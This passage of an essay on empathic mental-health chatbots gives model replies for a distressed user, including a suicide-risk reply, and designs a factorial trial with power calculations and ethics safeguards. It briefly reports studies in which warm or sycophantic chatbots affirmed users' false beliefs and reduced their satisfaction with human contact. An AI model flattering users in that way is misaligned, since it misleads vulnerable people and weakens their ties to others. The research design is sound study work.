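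The limits should tighten earlier for younger users. Turkle argues that children should not use relational AI at all, because an adult who hears "I'll always be on your side" can compare it with friends who have turned up to help, while a child has less to compare it with. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences also cites a study of adolescents in which the share showing signs of reliance on AI companions rose from 17% to 24% between two surveys. The chatbots may not have caused that rise, and a stricter limit may not have prevented it. A 14-year-old who discloses a painful secret needs to feel understood as much as an adult does, so chatbots should keep validating younger users while removing relationship-seeking and involving trusted adults sooner.

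### One user on three different nights

Suppose the woman whose sister has gone silent writes after a bad day. She cried in a meeting, her manager noticed, and there is still no message from her sister. A calibrated reply might be:

> "Crying in front of your manager, after three weeks without hearing from your sister, sounds exhausting. Which of those is weighing on you more tonight?"

The reply uses two details she supplied and takes no position on why her sister is silent. It asks one question, which gives her a chance to correct the emphasis. It doesn't mention a therapist or a helpline, because nothing she has said suggests danger and an automatic referral might sound like an attempt to end the conversation. Some evidence supports this specificity. Leaving out the referral is a judgement, and would be wrong if she had said that she hadn't slept for days or couldn't get through work.

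On the tenth night of the same worry, she asks again whether her sister hates her. She has had no new information since the first night, and after each conversation she has felt better for an hour or two:

> "It still hurts not to know, and I can't tell you what she thinks. We've gone over this for ten nights, and you've said the relief fades quickly. Shall we draft one short message to her, or work out how to tell your friend at work what's been going on?"

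The tone is as kind as before, but the chatbot doesn't offer another list of innocent reasons for the silence. It tells her what it has noticed, so she can disagree, and gives her a choice that leads out of the conversation. It neither invites her back tomorrow nor forbids her to return. It suggests a friend she has mentioned, which is easier to act on than "reach out to your support network".

Most of this reply is based on judgement. Ten nights is not a validated threshold, and a user might hear "we've gone over this" as impatience. If she did, the chatbot should acknowledge that and ask what she had hoped for. Continuing with the plan would repeat the mistake of a therapist who ignores a client's correction.

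Later she writes that she doesn't want to be alive any more. The reply now has to change in almost every part:

> "That sounds like a lot of pain, and I'm taking it seriously. Are you thinking about killing yourself, and are you in immediate danger? If you might act on it, call emergency services now. In the US, you can call or text 988 at any time. I'm an AI and can't send anyone to you, but we can keep talking while you contact them. Who could be with you tonight?"

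The chatbot still offers validation, but only of her pain. It avoids calling the pain "unbearable", because that could seem to confirm that she can't survive it. It asks directly about suicide, which clinical guidance supports. It offers to continue the conversation when it gives the referral, and it states that it is an AI because she needs to know that nobody is on the way.

If she refuses to call, the chatbot should ask what is stopping her and help her find another way to reach someone, such as texting a person she trusts. It should not return to the sister's silence until it has dealt with the danger, even if the user changes the subject.

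The support for asking, staying and referring comes from research and practice with human helpers. No trial has shown that this combination makes a chatbot's users safer. A developer should have clinicians review the wording and should test it, under supervision, with people who have been through such a crisis.

### Misread risk, culture and monitoring

A calibrated chatbot will sometimes choose the wrong settings. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations between language models and 109 office workers, who rated the empathy of the replies as they went. A language model predicting these ratings on a five-level scale was right 48.7% of the time. The ratings measured perceived empathy, not danger, but they show how hard it is to tell from a transcript what a user wanted. One poor reply also considerably lowered the rating of a whole conversation, so one clumsy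 adjustment could undo the benefit of several good ones.

A developer can allow for errors by choosing how sure the chatbot must be before it acts. Let p be the probability that the user is in danger, M the harm of failing to act when they are, and N the harm of acting when they are not. Acting is better when:

p > N / (N + M)

If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question about safety, the chatbot should ask whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Alerting a relative unnecessarily does more damage, because the user may lose privacy and stop confiding. If missing the danger is only five times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold rises to about 17%. These ratios are invented, and choosing real ones is a moral decision, but the formula shows why one risk score shouldn't trigger every response at once, since a drastic step needs stronger evidence than a gentle question.

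Cultural differences make misreading more likely. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a user from the Global South who felt sad after breaking family rules and hurting their mother. The chatbot replied that the user's worth didn't depend on other people's words or actions. The reply was meant to validate the user, but it treated the mother's pain as a threat to the user's self-esteem, when the user was worried about their duty to her. In other sessions, messages about a minority faith's ritual set off warnings about extremism, so cultural differences can also cause errors in automated risk judgements.

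The style of empathy also varies. Branch and Covaci cite research suggesting that most language models use an explicit, "English" style, which differs from the more indirect empathy common in Chinese conversation. Setting a style for each country would still stereotype users, because people within a culture differ. Suh and colleagues found that people who habitually reframe their problems to feel better wanted less empathy from the AI when discussing personal or work issues. Asking "Do you want help thinking this through, or would you rather just talk?" is less presumptuous than guessing from a name or location, though some people won't know what they need.

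Calibration also requires the chatbot to remember users across conversations. Without memory, it will respond to a user's tenth night of distress as if it were the first and offer the same reassurance again. With memory, it can notice the pattern, but the company then holds a record of the user's private fears. The design guidance for teenagers also warns that remembering personal details can deepen attachment. It recommends letting users delete memories, though this would also remove the information the chatbot needs to calibrate its responses.

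A company could limit the intrusion by storing only a note that a topic has recurred, not the messages themselves, and by letting users see and correct it. The note would be enough for the tenth-night reply, but not for recognising a friend she had mentioned. Age checks are also intrusive, because to apply stricter limits to teenagers, a chatbot must ask users for proof of age or infer their age from what they write.

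Monitoring may also change what people disclose. Someone who learns that a certain phrase triggers an alert may avoid the phrase, and the chatbot would then miss the danger the monitoring was meant to detect. Telling users in advance what the chatbot records and when it would involve another person is honest, but will probably lead some of them to say less.

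## How the trade-offs could be tested

Much of the case for calibrated empathy rests on judgement, as do most of the restrictions that companies and lawmakers have adopted. A randomised trial could replace some of that judgement with evidence if it varied separately the behaviours that earlier experiments varied together. For example, in laboratory tests of the steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used, making the model more relationship-seeking also raised its sycophancy score, from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest.

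Comparing one warm chatbot with one cold one can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose validation improved depression by 0.15 standard deviations and a chatbot's claims to have feelings worsened it by the same amount. A chatbot with both would do no better or worse than a chatbot with neither. The developer might conclude that style doesn't matter, without learning that it could keep the validation and drop the claims.

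### Eight versions of one chatbot

In a factorial trial, researchers switch several features on or off independently. Three features with two settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the chatbot. For the woman whose sister has gone silent, the settings might look like this:

| Feature | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of feeling | "Your sister hasn't replied for three weeks." | "Three weeks without a reply would hurt, and it makes sense that you can't sleep." |
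| Claim of inner feeling | None | "It makes me sad to read this." |
| Referral style, when a referral is due | A helpline template | The same number, with a question about what makes it hard to call |

Every participant would count towards all three comparisons. Among 3,000 chatbot users, 1,500 would receive validation and 1,500 would not, and both halves would contain the same mix of the other two features. Three separate trials of that size would need 9,000 people and still couldn't show whether validation works differently when the chatbot also claims to have feelings.

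The versions must differ only in the intended features, which is difficult because a model told not to validate may also write shorter replies or agree less. Before the trial, raters should score a large sample of replies for validation, claimed feeling, agreement, length and quality of advice, without knowing which version wrote each one. All eight versions should also have the same instruction not to endorse a doubtful belief.

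The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects this kind of matching in device trials. Its briefing paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), explains that people in mental-health trials often improve on a placebo, so the control product should match the real one in everything, including the time people spend on it, except the therapeutic element. Law360 reported that an official told the agency's advisers it still wanted advice on reasonable control groups for generative chatbots and on how to keep participants from knowing which treatment they have. Hiding the treatment is manageable with eight similar versions, since users of the exercise coach that Li and colleagues built could barely tell its three levels of empathy apart.

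### Participants, and a group without the chatbot

The trial should recruit adults who score at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, the usual threshold for moderate symptoms. Researchers should also record loneliness and previous chatbot use, since both could change the results. Participants would use the chatbot as much as they liked for six months, because fixed daily sessions would rule out the heavy use that worries people most. The researchers would contact them again three months after that.

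Comparing the eight versions with one another would show which is best, but even the best could be worse than no chatbot, so the trial also needs a group without one. Participants in that group need another activity, because a waiting list alone would make the chatbot look more effective than it is. Earlier trials used word games, a daily journal entry or texting with a fellow student, and each comparison tests something different. Journalling is probably the fairest choice because it takes a similar amount of time and invites people to describe their feelings.

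Researchers can't stop people in the journal group from using other chatbots, such as ChatGPT. A third of the British adults in Kirk's main trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and 8% did so weekly. If 30% of the journal group used a chatbot that had the same effect as the one being tested, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be measured as 0.14, and the trial would need about twice as many people to detect it.

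People's preferences also complicate the comparison. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds an advantage for AI support only among people who chose it, but AI support shifts people's preferences whether or not they chose it. A trial that gives a chatbot to people who would rather talk to a friend could therefore understate its value to those who want one. Researchers should ask about preferences before assigning anyone and again at the end, because a shift towards confiding in AI is itself an outcome worth measuring.

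### Outcomes for each meaning of "safer"

| Outcome | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Acute harm | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour in a clinician's interview, with severe psychotic or manic episodes counted separately |
| Disclosure of risk | Share of people reporting suicidal thoughts in the interview who have told the chatbot, and share who have told a person |
| Emotional dependence | A dependence scale, plus the effects of a planned week without the chatbot |
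| Mental health | PHQ-9 for depression, GAD-7 for anxiety, and a measure of daily functioning |
| Human help and company | Appointments attended, helpline calls that connected, and hours with other people from short phone diaries |
| False beliefs affirmed | Agreement with a mistaken claim in set conversations, and whether the user still believes it a week later |

Existing scales may not measure dependence well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared them with young adults' own accounts of whether they depended on AI. Participants rated one item, "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", from 1 to 5. The median was 2.5 among people who considered themselves dependent and 1 among the others, so counting only people who agreed with the item would miss at least half of those who considered themselves dependent. Hours of use didn't match people's accounts well either.

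Transcripts provide some evidence of dependence, but it is ambiguous. In the companion chats that *From Reliance to Overreliance* analyses, one user felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. The user could have been dependent on the chatbot or responding sensibly to having no alternative. A planned week without the chatbot would help to distinguish the two. A dependent user might sleep badly, cancel plans or give up before the week ended, while someone who merely found the chatbot useful would mostly be inconvenienced.

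To measure disclosure, researchers need to know both what users tell the chatbot and what they tell the clinician. If fewer users of one version mention suicide to the chatbot, they may be less suicidal, or that version may have discouraged them from mentioning it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by using the clinician's interviews to count how many users of each version had suicidal thoughts to disclose.

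The diary should ask about satisfaction with social contact as well as hours spent with other people, because a person could see friends as often as before and get less from it. In a three-week experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, users of a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social contact and nearly as likely to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family.

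To test whether chatbots agree with false beliefs, researchers could have every participant discuss the same few health questions each month, with a common mistake built into the wording. Ordinary conversations wouldn't work because nobody can check claims such as a user's belief that her sister hates her. A large difference in this outcome is plausible because warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with incorrect beliefs in the warmth-training study by Ibrahim and colleagues, according to the University of Oxford's press release.

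### Fixing the exchange rate first

A trial with this many outcomes will almost certainly produce a mixture of gains and losses, and people who already favour restriction will then emphasise the gains. The remedy is to publish the exchange rate before anyone sees the data. For a single pair of outcomes, it takes the form:

restriction is worthwhile if (cases of dependence prevented) > k × (recoveries from depression lost)

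Here k is the number of cases of dependence that people consider as bad as one lost recovery. If removing a feature prevented 43 cases of dependence per 1,000 users but led to 15 fewer recoveries, the restriction would be worthwhile only if k were below 43/15, or about 2.9. If "dependence" means the mild pattern that Kirk and colleagues counted, in which liking falls while sadness at parting rises, k might reasonably be 5, and the restriction would do more harm than good. If it means that people have stopped seeing their friends, k might be 1, and the benefit would easily outweigh the harm.

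Statistics can't determine the value of k, but a panel that includes clinicians, people who have been depressed and people who have struggled to give up a chatbot could set it. The panel should publish its disagreements. Acute harm probably shouldn't be part of the formula, because a chatbot version that made suicidal behaviour more likely would be unacceptable however much it reduced loneliness.

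Researchers should also specify how large a loss the trial must rule out, because "no significant difference" can mean that the trial was too small. With 1,500 people on each side of a comparison, the 95% interval for the difference in depression would extend about 0.07 standard deviations either way. If removing claims of feeling had no measured effect, any harm to the average user's mood would probably be smaller than that.

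### Working out the numbers

Trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the equivalent formula uses the two risks, p₁ and p₂:

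n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Effect to detect | People on each side |
|---|---|
| A difference of d = 0.2 in depression | about 390 |
| One more person in 23 with the mild dependency pattern, from a base of 21% | about 1,500 |
| One more person in 200 with serious dependence, from a base of 2% | about 14,000 |
| A fifth fewer suicide attempts, from a base of 1 in 200 | about 70,000 |
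| A fifth fewer suicides in a year, from a base of 9 in 100,000 | about 3.9 million |

The second row uses Kirk and colleagues' result. Their odds ratio of 1.28 and number needed to harm of 23 imply that about 21% of people with the colder chatbots showed the pattern. With roughly 800 people in each group, an ordinary two-sided test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect that size. The base rates for serious dependence and suicide attempts are invented for illustration.

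Measuring a continuous outcome at baseline can reduce the number of participants needed. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* planned to recruit 220 people to detect a difference of 0.30, for which the simple formula requires about 350 in total. Adjusting for each person's starting score multiplies the requirement by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between first and last scores. If ρ is 0.6, the requirement falls from 350 to 224.

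Detecting an interaction takes four times as many participants as detecting a main effect of the same size. To test whether validation works differently when a chatbot claims to have feelings, researchers estimate validation's effect among people who hear those claims and among people who don't, then subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses only half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. Detecting an interaction of d = 0.2 would therefore take about 3,100 people in total, and detecting one half that size would take about 12,500.

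A reasonable compromise is 3,000 chatbot users, or 375 for each version, plus 500 people with journals. That is enough for the first two rows of the table and just about enough to detect an interaction of 0.2. The journal group is larger because some of its members may use chatbots anyway. If a quarter of the participants dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 4,700 people. They would also need to name one or two main outcomes in advance, because testing every outcome for every feature would produce several false positives.

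### Why suicide attempts can't be the main outcome

If 1 in 200 participants attempted suicide during the trial, 3,000 chatbot users would make about 15 attempts. If people who received no validation made 11 of those attempts and people who received it made 4, the difference would not be statistically significant. The split would have to reach 12 to 3, and by then the trial would have seriously harmed participants.

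Researchers therefore need substitute outcomes that occur more often and can affect whether someone attempts suicide. Candidates include suicidal thoughts reported in the clinician's interview, completion of a safety plan with the chatbot's help, and actual contact with a crisis service. Another is the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous situations that the chatbot fails to recognise. At their November 2025 meeting, the FDA's outside advisers supported measuring this rate, according to the agency's summary.

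None of these substitute measures guarantees that a chatbot version is safer. A version might lead more people to complete a safety plan without changing what they do in a crisis. With participants' consent, researchers could follow their hospital and death records for several years and pool the results with those of other trials. This might eventually produce enough events to check whether the substitute measures predict serious harm.

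### Cheaper designs and what they miss

Researchers can also randomise single messages. Each time a user expresses a painful feeling, the chatbot includes or omits a sentence of validation at random, and researchers record whether the user then says more, corrects the chatbot or leaves. With 500 people and 40 such moments each, the study would have 20,000 randomised messages, and researchers could compare each person's reactions with and without validation. This design is good for improving wording, but it can't detect effects that build up or fade over weeks, as the appeal of the friendlier chatbot did in Kirk's trial. Users might also find it odd if the chatbot sounded understanding in one message and flat in the next.

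Staged rollouts can include many more users than academic trials. A company could give a new version to a random group of users first and let outside researchers analyse the results. With about four million people in each group, it could detect a 5% relative change in the share of users who express suicidal plans, if that share starts at 0.15%. But an update usually changes many things at once, and users who receive it lose the version they knew, so the effect of any one change would be hard to isolate. The company would also mostly see what people do inside its product, so it couldn't tell whether a drop in suicidal messages meant that fewer users were suicidal or that fewer were confiding in the chatbot. Outside analysis helps only if the researchers can choose the questions and publish results the company doesn't like.

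Researchers can use simulated users for tests that would be unethical with real ones, such as having a chatbot refuse to talk to someone who has just disclosed a suicide plan. Speakers from MIT recommended them to the FDA's advisers for stress-testing rare situations without using patients' data. Simulated users are best for weeding out dangerous versions of a chatbot before a trial begins. But they can't show how a chatbot affects someone's family relationships, or whether it makes them lonelier over six months.

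People can also donate their conversations to researchers. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* analyses 187,093 conversations from 766 people who completed a depression questionnaire. Vecchione and colleagues let the participants in their diary study share transcripts if they wished. Such records show gradual changes that laboratory conversations miss. For example, one of Vecchione's participants noticed the habit only after a conversation had upset them. But people who volunteer their histories are unusual, and they may delete the most revealing parts before sharing them. Researchers also can't tell from these records whether a style of reply caused depression or depression led to that style of reply.

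The sensible order is to screen versions with simulated users, refine the wording with randomised messages, and then run the factorial trial. Researchers could afterwards use a staged rollout to look for rare harms that the trial was too small to find.

### Trials and guidance now under way

Several registered trials compare a chatbot with other kinds of support. The ISRCTN protocol *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* includes a second experiment that compares Kai with individual counselling and a waiting list. Researchers testing Emohaa, a chatbot on the Chinese platform WeChat, plan to assign 222 distressed young adults to the chatbot, counselling or a waiting list, according to the registry copy on Syfrah.

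AEA RCT Registry's *AI companion and the mental health of the elderly* describes a Peking University study that assigns whole villages either to receive an AI companion or to carry on as usual. This lets researchers see whether the companion affects neighbours who don't use it, but people in the same village resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 30 participants per village and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the study would need 1 + 29 × 0.05, or about 2.5, times as many people as a trial that randomised individuals.

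Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study* lists a trial of 204 people already in therapy, half of whom might add a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The entry describes the trial as double-blind, although participants must know whether researchers have asked them to use a chatbot. In Veeva's *Evaluating Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Depression Management*, patients rate the empathy of an AI system. None of these five trials varies the AI's validation, claims of feeling or referral style, so they won't show which kind of empathy to restrict, even if they all succeed.

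The FDA's advisers wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list, exclude few people, and measure outcomes beyond the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, such as daily functioning. They also favoured starting under a clinician's supervision and loosening it in steps. But their meeting covered products intended to diagnose or treat a mental-health condition. Its chair said it would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which are what most people confide in.

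In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. For an app that people use when distressed, this would mean testing it partly on its customers, so it would make sense only if the monitoring could detect slow harms such as dependence. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* points out that the FDA paper is a basis for discussion, not draft guidance.

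Britain is closer to a detailed standard. With money from the Wellcome charity, the medicines regulator MHRA and the health-evaluation body NICE are working on how to assess digital mental-health products. According to MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a standard for the main clinical studies of these products went out for public consultation in June 2026 and should appear in early 2027. It covers control groups, samples, outcomes and length of follow-up. A standard that called for testing features separately would help answer this question more than one that only called for testing whether the whole product works.

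### What people at risk could be asked to accept

Researchers can justify randomly assigning treatments when informed people disagree about which is better. They disagree about validation for someone with moderate depression, so a trial could compare a validating chatbot with a plainer one, provided the plainer one still answers questions and responds to danger. But clinical guidance favours talking openly with a suicidal person, so no participant in crisis should get a chatbot that ends the conversation.

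Referral style is harder to test. Some clinicians would already consider the helpline template inferior, but New York's law accepts it, so many users could receive it outside the trial. An ethics board might allow the comparison among people with suicidal thoughts but no plan, if both groups got the helpline number immediately and a call from a trained person the same day. The call would protect participants but also make the two groups more alike, so the trial would probably underestimate how much the chatbot's wording matters to people who get no such call.

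The warmer versions carry their own risk, because they would expose depressed people to claims of feeling that the researchers believe are false and that may increase attachment. Companion apps already make such claims, but a company's conduct is a poor standard for research. It would be better to ask each volunteer beforehand whether they would accept a chatbot that talks as if it had feelings. Anyone who says no could still join and be randomly assigned to one of the four versions that make no such claims. Researchers would have to analyse these volunteers separately, and those who said yes would know what to expect, which might weaken the effect. The trial should exclude minors, at least until it has results for adults.

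Excluding everyone at high risk would be safer for the researchers, but the trial wouldn't show how restricting empathic responses affects those users. The *Therapy and Tech Study*, for example, excludes anyone with a past hospital stay for suicidality. A trial could instead start with moderately distressed people and admit those at higher risk after the first few hundred participants finish without serious problems.

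Supervision on that scale would be demanding. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff in the Therabot trial intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Only about half of the 210 participants used the chatbot during the treatment period. At a similar rate, 3,000 users might need 400 safety interventions a month. If they wrote as much as Therabot's users, they would send about 780,000 messages in four weeks, too many for staff to read. Software would have to flag the worrying ones, and staff would have to be on call day and night and regularly check a random sample of the rest.

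An independent board should see the results by version during the trial and have the power to stop any version. Suicide attempts would be too rare for the board to wait for statistical significance, so it should review every serious event and pause a version if the conversation seems to have contributed. For more common outcomes, such as a marked rise in depression scores, the board needs stricter thresholds at each review, because checking five times at the usual 5% level would raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

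People can't give careful consent in the middle of a crisis, so before the chatbot is switched on, researchers should tell participants who may read their messages, what would lead staff to call them and when their access will end. Participants should also name someone the staff can contact. Someone who has confided in the chatbot for six months may miss it badly, so the researchers should reduce access gradually, offer a person to talk to and check on participants throughout the next three months.
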